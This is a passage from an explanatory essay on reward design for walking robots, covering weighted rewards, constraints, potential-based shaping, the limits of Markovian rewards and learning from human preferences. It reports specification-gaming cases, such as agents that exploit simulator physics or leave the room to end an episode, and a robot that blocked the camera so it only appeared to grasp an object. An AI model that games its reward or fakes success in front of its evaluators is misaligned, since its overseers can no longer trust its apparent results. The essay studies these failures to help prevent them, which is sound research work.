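The list doesn't include resistance to shoves either. The robot learned that from simulated pushes, which initially had a force of 200 to 800 newtons but lasted only 0.02 seconds, so the strongest delivered 16 newton-seconds. The laboratory test used a falling weight on a rope to pull the robot with up to 214 newtons for half a second, or 107 newton-seconds. The robot failed the strongest backward pull and, in some sideways tests, withstood a stronger pull but failed a weaker one. The researchers kept the reward function but changed the simulated pushes to 20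 to 200 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and the new controller passed every test.

### A weight is an exchange rate

A designer who asks a robot to walk upright and at the commanded speed wants it to do both. A weighted sum instead lets the robot make up for doing worse on one by doing better on the other. In PhoneBot's score, leaning 17 degrees loses 0.87 points, the same as missing the commanded speed by 0.16 m/s. Whoever chose the two weights made these errors equivalent, whether or not they calculated the equivalence.

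An invented example shows how bad the trade can get. Suppose the reward for a four-legged robot is

v + 0.5 · u

where v is its forward speed in metres per second and u is the cosine of the angle between the vertical and a line from its belly to its back. A robot that walks upright at 1 m/s, with u = 0.98, scores 1.49. A robot that slides on its back has u = −1 and scores v − 0.5, so it wins as soon as it slides faster than about 2 m/s. For a humanoid whose u follows the long axis of the torso, as in the section on posture, lying on the back gives u = 0. Sliding then wins above 1.49 m/s.

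Raising the weight on u from 0.5 to 5 would mean the four-legged robot had to slide at almost 11 m/s to outscore the walker, but it would also increase the penalty for harmless leaning. On a hill where the body has to pitch by 26 degrees, u drops from 0.98 to 0.90. With the larger weight, the robot loses as many points as it would gain from moving 0.4 m/s faster, so it may score higher by avoiding the hill.

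Capping the speed term helps more. In PhoneBot's score, perfect tracking adds 4 points and a horizontal trunk subtracts 10, so no speed can make up for lying flat. Small trades between tilt and speed are still possible, including the one between 17 degrees and 0.16 m/s.

### Documented cases in locomotion

In the best-known early case, the faulty term was an extra reward that the designers had added to help learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a controller to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

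Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the mistake with a numerical example. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With these rewards, a bicycle that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

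Scoring speed can also reward falling. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, through random variation and selection, and scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that he hoped for limbs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid creatures that toppled over, some with a somersault to carry them further. They exploited the weakness described in the section on posture, that a falling robot has the speed of a good walker. Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before scoring began.

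A later attempt to evolve jumping shows how fixing one gap can open another. Peter Krcah first scored the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose off the ground. The new winners were long poles with heavy tops, which tipped over head first and swung their feet into the air. Their scores were almost ten times as high, and Krcah discovered why only when he watched them.

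Researchers wanted a large stock of gaits from which a damaged six-legged robot could choose, so they searched for the fastest gait at every combination of contact times for its six feet. They expected to find no gait with 0 per cent contact for all six, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. People often retell this as the story of a robot that was supposed to minimise foot contact. Lehman and colleagues class it as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, not as a misspecified goal, and that seems right, because a robot with broken feet could use such a gait. Under a specification of ordinary walking the same gait would be a failure, but a formula that counts only contacts between feet and floor could not detect that the robot was on its elbows.

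The simulated cheetah that runs on its back is also a doubtful case of specification gaming. HalfCheetah is a two-legged figure confined to a vertical plane and rewarded for its speed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes a controller that learned to slide along upside down. Irpan's guess is that the controller first found, through random movements, that falling forwards scored more than standing still. It then found that a strong push turned the fall into a somersault, which scored slightly more. Once the figure reliably landed on its back, wriggling forwards was easier to learn than getting up and running.

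Irpan calls this a poor local optimum and thinks such failures are far more common than clever exploits of a reward. One can tell the two apart by scoring the intended behaviour with the same formula and comparing it with the learned behaviour. The circling bicycle earns more than one that rides to the goal, so the formula is wrong. If a cheetah on its feet can outrun one on its back, the intended gait already earns more and training has failed to find it, as with PhoneBot's lopsided walk. The formula still has a gap, because a fast enough slide would earn just as much.

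In other cases the flaw is in the simulated physics. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft creatures made of small cells, in a simulator that saved time by taking larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a handful of cells. With such large steps, their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them back up. The creatures used the energy this added to vibrate across the ground. Cheney's group increased the damping at the floor, raised the minimum size and changed the rule for the time step.

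Learned controllers still exploit simulators, as Kordos and colleagues' four-legged robot did in 2026 when it trained without limits on torque and joint speed.

### Multiplying the terms

The designer can multiply the terms instead of adding them, as in ManiSkill's walking task. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, by Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, computes its running score by multiplying forward speed by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the robot drifts sideways or turns, so a robot that veers off at high speed scores little.

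In the invented example, the designer could replace the sum with v · (u + 1) / 2. The upright walker now scores 0.99, and the robot on its back scores zero at any speed. But a robot on its side has u = 0 and scores half its speed, so it outscores the walker by sliding faster than 2 m/s. Speed can still make up for poor posture, although poor posture now reduces the score by a percentage.

To close the gap, the factor has to fall to zero as soon as the robot's posture becomes one the designer would reject. But a robot that starts in such a posture then gets no guidance from the reward, as with the Control Suite's score for a robot on the floor.

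### Ending the attempt on a fall

Ending the attempt penalises a single bad moment heavily without requiring the designer to choose a penalty weight. It also lets the designer state a condition directly. Mahankali and colleagues end an attempt when any part of the robot except a foot touches something, which would rule out both elbow-walking and sliding.

Ending an attempt early discourages failure only if continuing would earn reward. When most time steps score below zero, the best policy is to finish quickly. Irpan recounts a colleague's story of an agent that was meant to navigate a room but learned to walk straight out of bounds, because this ended the attempt without a penalty and staying usually lowered its score. Energy penalties create the same incentive, because movement uses power. Mahankali's group therefore added a survival bonus of 200 to their energy term, which keeps the term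 positive as long as the estimated power stays below 200 watts.

Sims's tall creatures would have got around the rule in another way. They were scored on average speed, so if the trial had ended when they hit the ground, the average would have covered only the time while they were falling fast.

Penalising termination can also shape a gait. The MIT Humanoid's attempt ends, with a penalty of 100 points, if the robot tilts by more than about 44 degrees, moves or spins too fast, or collides with itself. When trained without the reward terms for posture, height and leg position, it ran with its legs turned inwards. Jeon's group thinks the most likely reason is that this stance steadied the robot from side to side early in training, when avoiding termination mattered most. Robots trained this way kept the stance and often failed in fast turns.

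### Limits in place of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the training algorithm a score to maximise and a set of quantities to keep below stated limits. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers with three reward terms (following the command, low torque and smooth commands) and eleven constraints. Six of the constraints limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, the body touching the ground or the trunk being too low or too tilted. The other five limit an average, such as the average speed at which the feet slip.

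The algorithm maximises

total score + (1/t) · Σ log(limit − cost)

The sum runs over the constraints, each cost is the measured amount of the unwanted thing, and t is a setting. The logarithm is nearly flat while the cost is far below its limit and drops without bound as the cost approaches it. A constraint therefore has little effect until the robot is close to breaking it. A network starts with random weights and breaks most limits, so the algorithm temporarily raises each broken limit to just above the current cost, then lowers the limit as the robot improves.

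Kim's group compared this with weights by giving a four-legged robot two rewards, for speed and low torque, and then trying to stop it from bumping its body, slipping or departing from the intended trot. Gait mismatch is the share of foot contacts that differ from those of the trot.

| Set-up | Rounds of tuning | Speed score | Body contact | Foot slip (m/s) | Gait mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
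| Two rewards only | – | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| With three more weighted terms | 9 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| With three constraints | 3 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Over the nine rounds of tuning, a weight of 100 on slipping left too much of it, while 10,000 nearly removed it but cut the speed score from 0.96 to 0.78. With a weight of 1,000, slip was 0.09 m/s, but it rose to 0.12 after the engineer added a term for the gait. In the version with constraints, adding the gait constraint also increased slip, from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but it stayed within the limit of 0.1. Kim's group designed both halves of this comparison, and with a luckier first guess at the weights, tuning would have taken fewer rounds. Even so, the amount of slip that a weight of 1,000 allows depends on the other terms in the reward, while a limit of 0.1 m/s stays the same.

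That advantage carried over between robots. The group tuned two set-ups on the robot Raibo, one with constraints and one with twelve weighted terms, and applied both to Anymal C, which is twice as heavy. The constrained controller followed commands about as well as before, while the twelve-term controller became much worse and moved its legs in an unnatural range. On Raibo, the twelve-term controller had been more accurate, with a tracking error of 0.36 against 0.50, but changing the formula for the tracking reward removed this difference.

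The group trained controllers for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, weighing from 11 to 135 kg, and changed only one reward weight from robot to robot. But they adjusted several limits to suit each robot's size, and set the range of Atlas's hips by hand after watching videos of the robot.

These constraints allow some violations. The robot may be too low or too tilted for 2.5 per cent of the time, or a quarter of a second in every ten seconds, averaged over many attempts. Simulated Atlas was outside its range 0.8 per cent of the time, which is well within the limit but would violate an "always" requirement in temporal logic. In 25 minutes outdoors, the real Raibo kept its joint angles, speeds and torques within range more than 99 per cent of the time. That check covered only quantities the robot's sensors measure directly, which excludes trunk height and contacts.

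The setting t also needs a sensible value. When the researchers made it ten times larger, unwanted body movement averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. When they made it ten times smaller, the robot stayed well within every limit but followed its commands less well. But one value worked for all seven robots. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) applies the approach to a two-legged robot called Bolt.

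A constraint can also put one aim strictly before another. Mahankali's group look for the controller that uses the least energy among those that do the task as well as possible. The best possible task score isn't known in advance, so the algorithm trains a second controller on the task alone and uses its score as the standard. Whenever the main controller scores lower, the algorithm increases the weight on the task.

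They compared this with ordinary training at nine fixed energy weights, including zero. The task was to move at or above a commanded speed between 0 and 1 m/s. On flat ground, their method had the best task score at every speed but used somewhat more energy at low speeds than the best-tuned fixed weight. On ground with 15 cm of roughness, it matched the fixed weights up to 0.4 m/s, beat them above that, and used less energy than the best-tuned one. Ordinary training without an energy term did badly on the rough ground, even when judged on the task alone. An energy term can evidently help training find a controller that does the task, as well as make it favour low energy use.

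### Hints that cancel out

Some reward terms are only there to help the robot learn, like the bicycle's bonus for riding towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such hints without changing which controllers are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For each move from a state s to the next state s′, the robot then receives an extra

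F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number equal to or slightly below 1. When it is below 1, later points count for less. The method is called potential-based shaping. In effect, the robot receives points for reaching a better state and loses them when it leaves.

In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, with γ = 1, the potential rises by 3 with each position toward the goal. A move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, and a move back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip loses 2 points, as it would without the hint.

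The same cancellation happens on any route. When one adds up the extra points with their discounts, the potential of each state between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potential of the first state and the discounted potential of the last remain. The first is the same for every controller, and the second shrinks towards zero over a long run if γ is below 1. If γ is 1, the final state must have a potential of zero. The extra points then leave the ranking of all controllers unchanged, including those that are not the best. Ng and colleagues also showed, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) recounts, that no other kind of added term preserves the best controllers in every environment.

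The guarantee preserves the original reward function, including any mistakes in it. Suppose the designer of the invented example keeps v as the reward and uses 0.5 · u as a potential. The robot loses 0.99 points once, when it rolls onto its back. If it then slides at 1.1 m/s, it earns 0.1 points more per time step than a robot that walks at 1 m/s, so it is ahead after ten steps. The potential may help the robot learn to stand, but it cannot make an upright posture part of the goal. A designer who requires an upright posture has to put it in the reward itself or in a constraint.

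Jeon and colleagues tested the method on the MIT Humanoid. They treated the reward terms for posture, height and leg position as hints, and trained ten controllers with the ordinary versions of these terms, ten with the potential-based versions and ten without these terms. They then compared the controllers on the remaining terms. The potential-based versions sped up learning only marginally, whereas earlier studies of simpler problems had reported much larger gains. Final scores varied less between runs with the potential-based terms, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the ordinary terms and 2.03 without these terms.

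The effect on body height was about what the theory predicts. The target was 0.60 m. Robots trained with the ordinary term ran at an average height of 0.596 m, while those trained with the potential-based term settled at 0.639 m, where they evidently scored better on the other reward terms.

Strictly speaking, the guarantee did not apply, because the discounted formula made training unstable. Jeon's group set γ to 1 in the hints but kept 0.99 for the rest of the training. The hint then splits into two parts:

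Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 · Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is proper shaping. The rest is an ordinary reward for posture, height and leg position, with a hundredth of the weight.

Both versions of the terms straightened the inward-turned legs. If that stance had been part of the best controller under the remaining terms, exact shaping could not have corrected it. The small leftover reward may have contributed, but the straight-legged robots trained with potential-based hints also scored slightly higher on the remaining terms than robots trained without hints. This suggests that the search was the main cause of the odd stance.

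The potential-based and ordinary terms differed most when the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based terms gave similar results across most of the range. With large weights on the ordinary terms, the robot satisfied the hints but ran less well, and the term for an upright torso had the worst effect. A runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns, so putting a large weight on keeping it vertical penalises good running.

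## What a reward function cannot express

Better formulas would have fixed most of the faults in the last section. But some requirements on walking cannot be expressed by any choice of terms and weights, because the reward at each moment normally depends only on that moment.

### The Markov property

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the robot's current state and action. Researchers call such a reward function Markovian. This restriction makes training easier because the algorithm can estimate future reward from a given state without recording how the robot got there. The value of a controller, written V, is the average total reward it collects.

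*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody has asked for it and not yet been served. If the state records only the requests and deliveries happening at that moment, no Markovian reward can do this, because whether a delivery should be rewarded depends on what happened earlier. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the designer includes in the state, and this one becomes Markovian if the state also records who is still waiting.

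### A stride that no reward can describe

Suppose a stride has two phases, and in each phase the robot steps with its left foot (L) or its right (R). The alternating strides LR and RL are acceptable. The strides LL and RR are hops on one foot, and they are not. If the state consists of the phase alone, the designer has four numbers to choose: a reward for each foot in phase 1 and a reward for each foot in phase 2. The values of the four strides are

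V(LR) = r₁(L) + r₂(R)

V(RL) = r₁(R) + r₂(L)

V(LL) = r₁(L) + r₂(L)

V(RR) = r₁(R) + r₂(R)

Adding the first two lines uses each of the four numbers once, and so does adding the last two. Therefore

V(LR) + V(RL) = V(LL) + V(RR)

If both alternating strides are optimal, with value M, the left side is 2M, so the right side must be 2M too. Neither hop can be worth more than M, so each must be worth exactly M, and both kinds of hopping are also optimal. Letting one alternating stride score higher than the other doesn't help, because if both still beat both hops, the left side would be larger than the right. Discounting doesn't help either, because it shrinks all the phase 2 rewards by the same factor.

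The designer can still single out one of the strides. With 1 point for a left step in phase 1 and 1 point for a right step in phase 2, LR earns 2 points, each hop earns 1 and RL earns nothing. That is enough if the designer is happy for the robot always to lead with its left foot. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a Markovian reward can make any single controller optimal, provided that controller always takes the same action in the same state. But the rest of the ranking is wrong, so a robot that has learned RL can improve its score by switching to a hop. Skalse and Abate judge a reward function by its whole ranking because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best controller.

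### Adding memory

The problem disappears if the state also records the last foot used. The designer can then give 1 point for a step with the other foot and nothing for a step with the same foot. The reward in phase 2 depends on both steps, so the four strides stop sharing the same four numbers and the equation no longer holds.

A real robot often needs no separate memory for this, because its pose already shows which step comes next, as when the left foot is planted in front and the right leg is swinging forward. Memory is needed when different histories lead to the same pose, such as one with the feet side by side. The reward machine that DeFazio and colleagues used for trotting supplies this memory, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes such machines in general as keeping enough memory to make a reward Markovian again.

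Recording the entire past would also work, but *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Two feet that are each up or down have 4 combinations, so 30 time steps have 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible contact histories, while the last foot used has only two possible values. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) addresses the general problem, using axioms for preferences that depend on the full history as the basis for reducing that history to a smaller state.

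A learner scored on past events needs a record of those events as well as the score. Atasever and colleagues' temporal-logic score covers 30 time steps, but their controller's input covers only 15, so a stumble 20 time steps ago can still lower the score after it has left the input. A good step can then look like a bad one, because the input doesn't show the stumble that lowered the score. Such errors may average out over many trials, but that takes more experience, and the controller still cannot learn to respond to an event that has left its input.

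### Which tasks are out of reach

The stride is a version of an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways of stating a task:

- a set of acceptable controllers, all of which should score higher than the rest
- a ranking of controllers, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length

For each of the three, they proved that no Markovian reward works for some tasks in some environments. One of their arguments also applies to the stride, and it doesn't require adding up rewards. Any controller can be turned into the best one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the score. Turning RL into LR requires changing the foot in both phases, and after the first change the robot is hopping. At least one hop must therefore score at least as well as the worse of the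 two alternating strides, for any discount and any rule for how actions change the state.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the grammar of a language and preferences to its meaning. It informally restates the theorem as saying that every finite environment has a task that reward cannot express. This claim is stronger than the original theorem and false, because in an environment with a single state, a designer can pick out any set of actions by giving them 1 point and the others none.

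Abel and colleagues also tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable controllers for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all conditions, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable controllers became less alike. Their program finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. They also found tasks that a reward can express in each of several environments separately but not with one formula for all of them, which matters for a robot that trains on many kinds of ground.

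Skalse and Abate looked at three kinds of task that engineers want, one of which is combining several scores. Suppose a designer totals speed and uprightness separately and ranks controllers by some rule about the two totals. A single Markovian reward can reproduce that ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, the reward can't rank controllers by the lower of the two totals, or by speed among those that meet a minimum for uprightness. The exchange rates in the last section are therefore unavoidable when one reward has to combine such totals. A designer can still multiply the terms at each moment, as ManiSkill does, but the ranking then no longer depends only on the totals.

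The next kind is caution. A designer may prefer a controller that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve to the total so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markovian reward can produce such a curved total across all possible trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. Whether a gamble is worthwhile depends on how much the robot has already earned, which the state does not normally include.

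They call the third kind modal, because it concerns what the robot could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". One-step capturability, from the section on balance, is also modal, because it requires the robot to be able to stop, whether or not it does. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states meet the requirement and write an ordinary reward for them, but that reward becomes wrong when the environment changes. If the motors weaken and a step takes longer, the old reward still applies at some speeds from which the robot can no longer recover.

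Specialised algorithms, such as the constrained training that Kim and colleagues used, exist for some tasks of all three kinds, so the results show a limit of the standard score, not of learning in general. Another approach is to replace the single number with an ordered list. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a reward with two components, where the second only breaks ties in the first. For example, avoiding falls could come first and saving energy second. The paper shows that the best controllers under such a reward, unlike those under constraints, keep many convenient properties of the single-number case.

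No alternative is better in every respect. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, pair by pair. One was linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL built from conditions that are true or false at each time step. An LTL formula can easily require the feet to alternate, but each trajectory either satisfies it or doesn't. In a fully predictable environment, LTL therefore cannot rank three controllers as good, passable and bad, whereas a Markovian reward can. Subramani and colleagues didn't compare how hard the 17 are to train with, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are impractical in general.

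They also found that a tiny change in the controller makes only a tiny change in its value under a Markovian reward, but can make the probability of satisfying an LTL formula jump. This difference matters for falls.

### Why "never falls" cannot come with a guarantee

Suppose a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each time step. Its chance of staying up for n steps is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

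which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The robot is certain to fall eventually, so it satisfies "always upright", with no time limit, with probability 0. A controller that really never falls satisfies it with probability 1.

In a test of 100,000 steps, or 33 minutes at fifty steps a second, the first robot has a 9.5 per cent chance of falling, so the two controllers look the same in about nine tests out of ten. A test of several million steps would probably tell them apart, but it would miss a controller that falls once in a billion steps.

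Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They considered a standard guarantee that, after a limited number of trials, the learner will with high probability have a controller close to the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on how rare events in the environment are.

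Their proof uses a machine with two buttons. Pressing either one nearly always does nothing. With a small probability p, one button leads to a good state for ever and the other to a bad state for ever, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The best controller keeps pressing the good button and is certain to succeed. Until the learner has seen one of the rare events, though, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time in at least one version of the machine. The chance of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, the learner therefore needs at least

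N = log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is about 1,600 presses when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million, and no fixed number of presses is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues extended this argument to every LTL formula that cannot be settled within a fixed number of steps, including a plain "always" or "eventually". The limit holds even if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action from any state, as long as it can't read the underlying probabilities. In experiments with existing algorithms on the two-button problem, the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of a good controller rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

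The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all environments. A robot may still learn to walk well, and an analyst who has a model of the robot may still be able to prove that it stays up. Recent work is compatible with the theorem. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports learning from fewer samples than a traditional method on formulas with and without time limits, but its results come from chosen environments and don't guarantee the same in all of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) deals with an asymptotic guarantee, which concerns what happens as experience grows without limit.

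### What windows and discounting change

A time limit restores the guarantee. Yang and colleagues proved that a learner can meet the standard for any formula with a fixed horizon, such as "upright for the next 30 minutes", which covers 90,000 steps. The controller that falls once in a million steps now succeeds with probability 0.914, and one that falls once in a billion steps succeeds with probability 0.9999. Because a small difference in the fall rate makes only a small difference to the probability of success, a learner can miss very rare events and still meet the standard.

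The drawback is that nothing after the window counts, so a robot that is toppling at the last step still passes if it is within its tilt limit. The designer can reduce this problem by also requiring a safe final state, such as one from which the robot can stop in one step.

Discounting makes the distant future matter less instead of cutting it off. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point loses half its weight in 69 steps, or 1.4 seconds at fifty steps a second. If the robot earns 1 point for every step it stays up, a controller that never falls is worth 100 points, and one with a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step is worth 99.99. With discounting, the learner can do nearly as well as possible without distinguishing between them. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that discounted tasks remain learnable when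 a finite automaton defines the goal, provided the underlying problem is learnable.

But the two controllers are now so close that a gait with the one-in-a-million risk scores higher if it earns 0.02 per cent more per step. A fall ten seconds from now also counts less than 1 per cent as much as an immediate fall. A designer who cares about rare falls has to choose a discount factor much closer to 1, and the guarantee then requires more experience.

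Knowing more about the environment helps too. If an engineer knew that every possible kind of slip happened at least once in a thousand attempts on average, 3,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing any given one. Nobody knows such a minimum rate for a robot on real floors.

### The case for a single reward

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals it holds for. They start from preferences between histories, meaning records of what happened, and between gambles over histories. A Markovian reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John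 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on rational choice, and the fifth is new.

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options are ranked or tied | No view on whether a fall is worse than a late delivery |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Gait A over B, B over C, and C over A |
| Independence | Mixing both options equally with a third doesn't reverse the preference | Top speed, subject to a limit on average tilting |
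| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst options is exactly as good as the middle one | No energy saving justifies any extra risk of a fall |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same first step before two histories scales the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Alternate feet, with only the phase in the state |

The last row returns to the stride example. Let d be how much better a right step is than a left step in phase 2. If the robot started with its left foot, the right step must be better, so d times some non-negative factor must be positive. If it started with its right foot, the left step must be better, so d times another non-negative factor must be negative. No d satisfies both conditions. Bowling and colleagues accept this counterexample and note that adding information to the state resolves it.

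Bowling and colleagues therefore agree with the critics on the mathematics but start from different assumptions. Two of them, David Abel and Will Dabney, also co-wrote the 2021 paper. That paper fixes the state before anyone chooses a task, whereas Bowling and colleagues let the designer's reward use information that the learner's state lacks. They also let the discount vary from step to step, while Skalse and Abate, and Subramani and colleagues, keep it constant.

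More fundamentally, Bowling and colleagues define a goal more narrowly than Skalse and Abate do. For Bowling and colleagues, two controllers that produce the same histories are equally good, and a goal doesn't refer to the environment. This excludes modal tasks, in which a history can be acceptable on one robot but unacceptable on another with weaker motors. Their account also excludes goals that break an axiom, which Skalse and Abate treat as ordinary tasks that the standard score cannot handle.

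Suppose a robot may be too tilted for at most 2.5 per cent of the time on average, and we prefer the fastest option within that limit. Gait A is too tilted for 2 per cent of the time and gait B, which is faster, for 4 per cent, so we prefer A. Now suppose we toss a coin before each trial, and the robot stands still and perfectly upright on heads and uses its gait on tails. The averages fall to 1 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B. Both are now within the limit, so we prefer B because it is faster, even though neither gait has changed.

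This looks like a fault in the goal if the limit is a convenient stand-in, since nobody thinks tilting is harmless at 2.4 per cent and intolerable at 2.6. It looks less like one if the limit is a maximum failure rate that a safety rule requires the engineer to meet. Absolute priorities are harder to defend, because if no benefit could justify any extra risk of a fall, a robot that is safest standing still should never walk.

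Even when a goal satisfies all five axioms, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing it from the designer's preferences, but the procedure has to rank every combination of observation and action. If each of PhoneBot's 52 inputs had ten possible values, there would be 10⁵² possible observations.

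## Inferring the specification from people, demonstrations and language models

Bowling and colleagues' procedure builds a reward from a designer's preferences, but no designer could rank anything like 10⁵² cases. A more practical approach is to collect a few hundred judgements, or a few minutes of recorded movement, and have an algorithm infer a reward from them. This relies on people being able to recognise a good gait far more easily than they can define one.

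### Comparing pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Their algorithm shows a person two video clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. Meanwhile a neural network, the reward model, learns to give every moment a score that accounts for the answers so far. If R_A and R_B are the total scores for clips A and B, the model's probability that the person prefers A is

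P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = −Σ [ m · ln P(A) + (1 − m) · ln P(B) ]

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, and m is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they called the clips equal. Suppose the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B. The model then gives A a probability of 0.73. If the person chooses A, this comparison adds 0.31 to the loss, and if they choose B, it adds 1.31.

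People sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random. This changes the predicted probability of answer A from P(A) to 0.9 · P(A) + 0.05, so no single answer can add more than about 3.0 to the loss.

The robot practises on the current reward model while the person compares clips of its latest attempts. Christiano and colleagues train several reward models and choose the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. This method only roughly identifies the most useful comparisons, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

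The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learned to flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls the task "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Training took about 900 comparisons between pairs of clips and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, so the person saw 30 to 60 minutes of movement, roughly 1 per cent of the total.

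For comparison, members of the team spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

b · (1 + 0.3 · h + 0.1 · p + 0.05 · s)

Here b is the speed of backward rotation, h the height of the body, p the sum of each motor command times the speed of its joint, and s the backward speed. The formula also produced a backflip, but OpenAI judged it much less elegant than the one trained from human feedback. The formula has no term for how the robot should land. The same team gave the feedback and judged both flips, so this was a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison.

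On eight standard tasks with known reward functions, training on 700 human comparisons gave results close to those of training on the true reward. One task used a four-legged robot called Ant, with a reward function that already included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers asked people to prefer clips in which Ant was "standing upright". Ant learned better from their answers than from simulated answers based on the reward function, apparently because their idea of upright was more useful than the bonus.

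### What a viewer cannot judge

The standard tasks also penalised high torque, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because viewers can't see torque on video. Similarly, a viewer would probably notice that PhoneBot always keeps the same foot in front when it walks, but not how much harder the motors in one leg are working. Hanley and colleagues' race-walking study suggests that few viewers would notice a flight phase of 0.03 seconds either.

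Training can also produce behaviour that only looks right. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth. A second camera angle might serve the same purpose for a gait, but the designer has to know which mistake viewers are making.

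Viewers see movement instead of single moments, and Christiano and colleagues found that getting the same results from still frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. But their reward model for robots scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so it has the limits described in the last section. *Preference Transformer* (2023) uses a reward model that takes earlier moments into account. With this model, Hopper learned from 300 human comparisons to do a double backflip, which requires keeping track of the number of rotations. A robot trained with a Markovian reward model failed to learn it.

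### Working backwards from demonstrations

If someone can demonstrate the behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning can replace comparisons of clips. It starts with recordings of good behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal.

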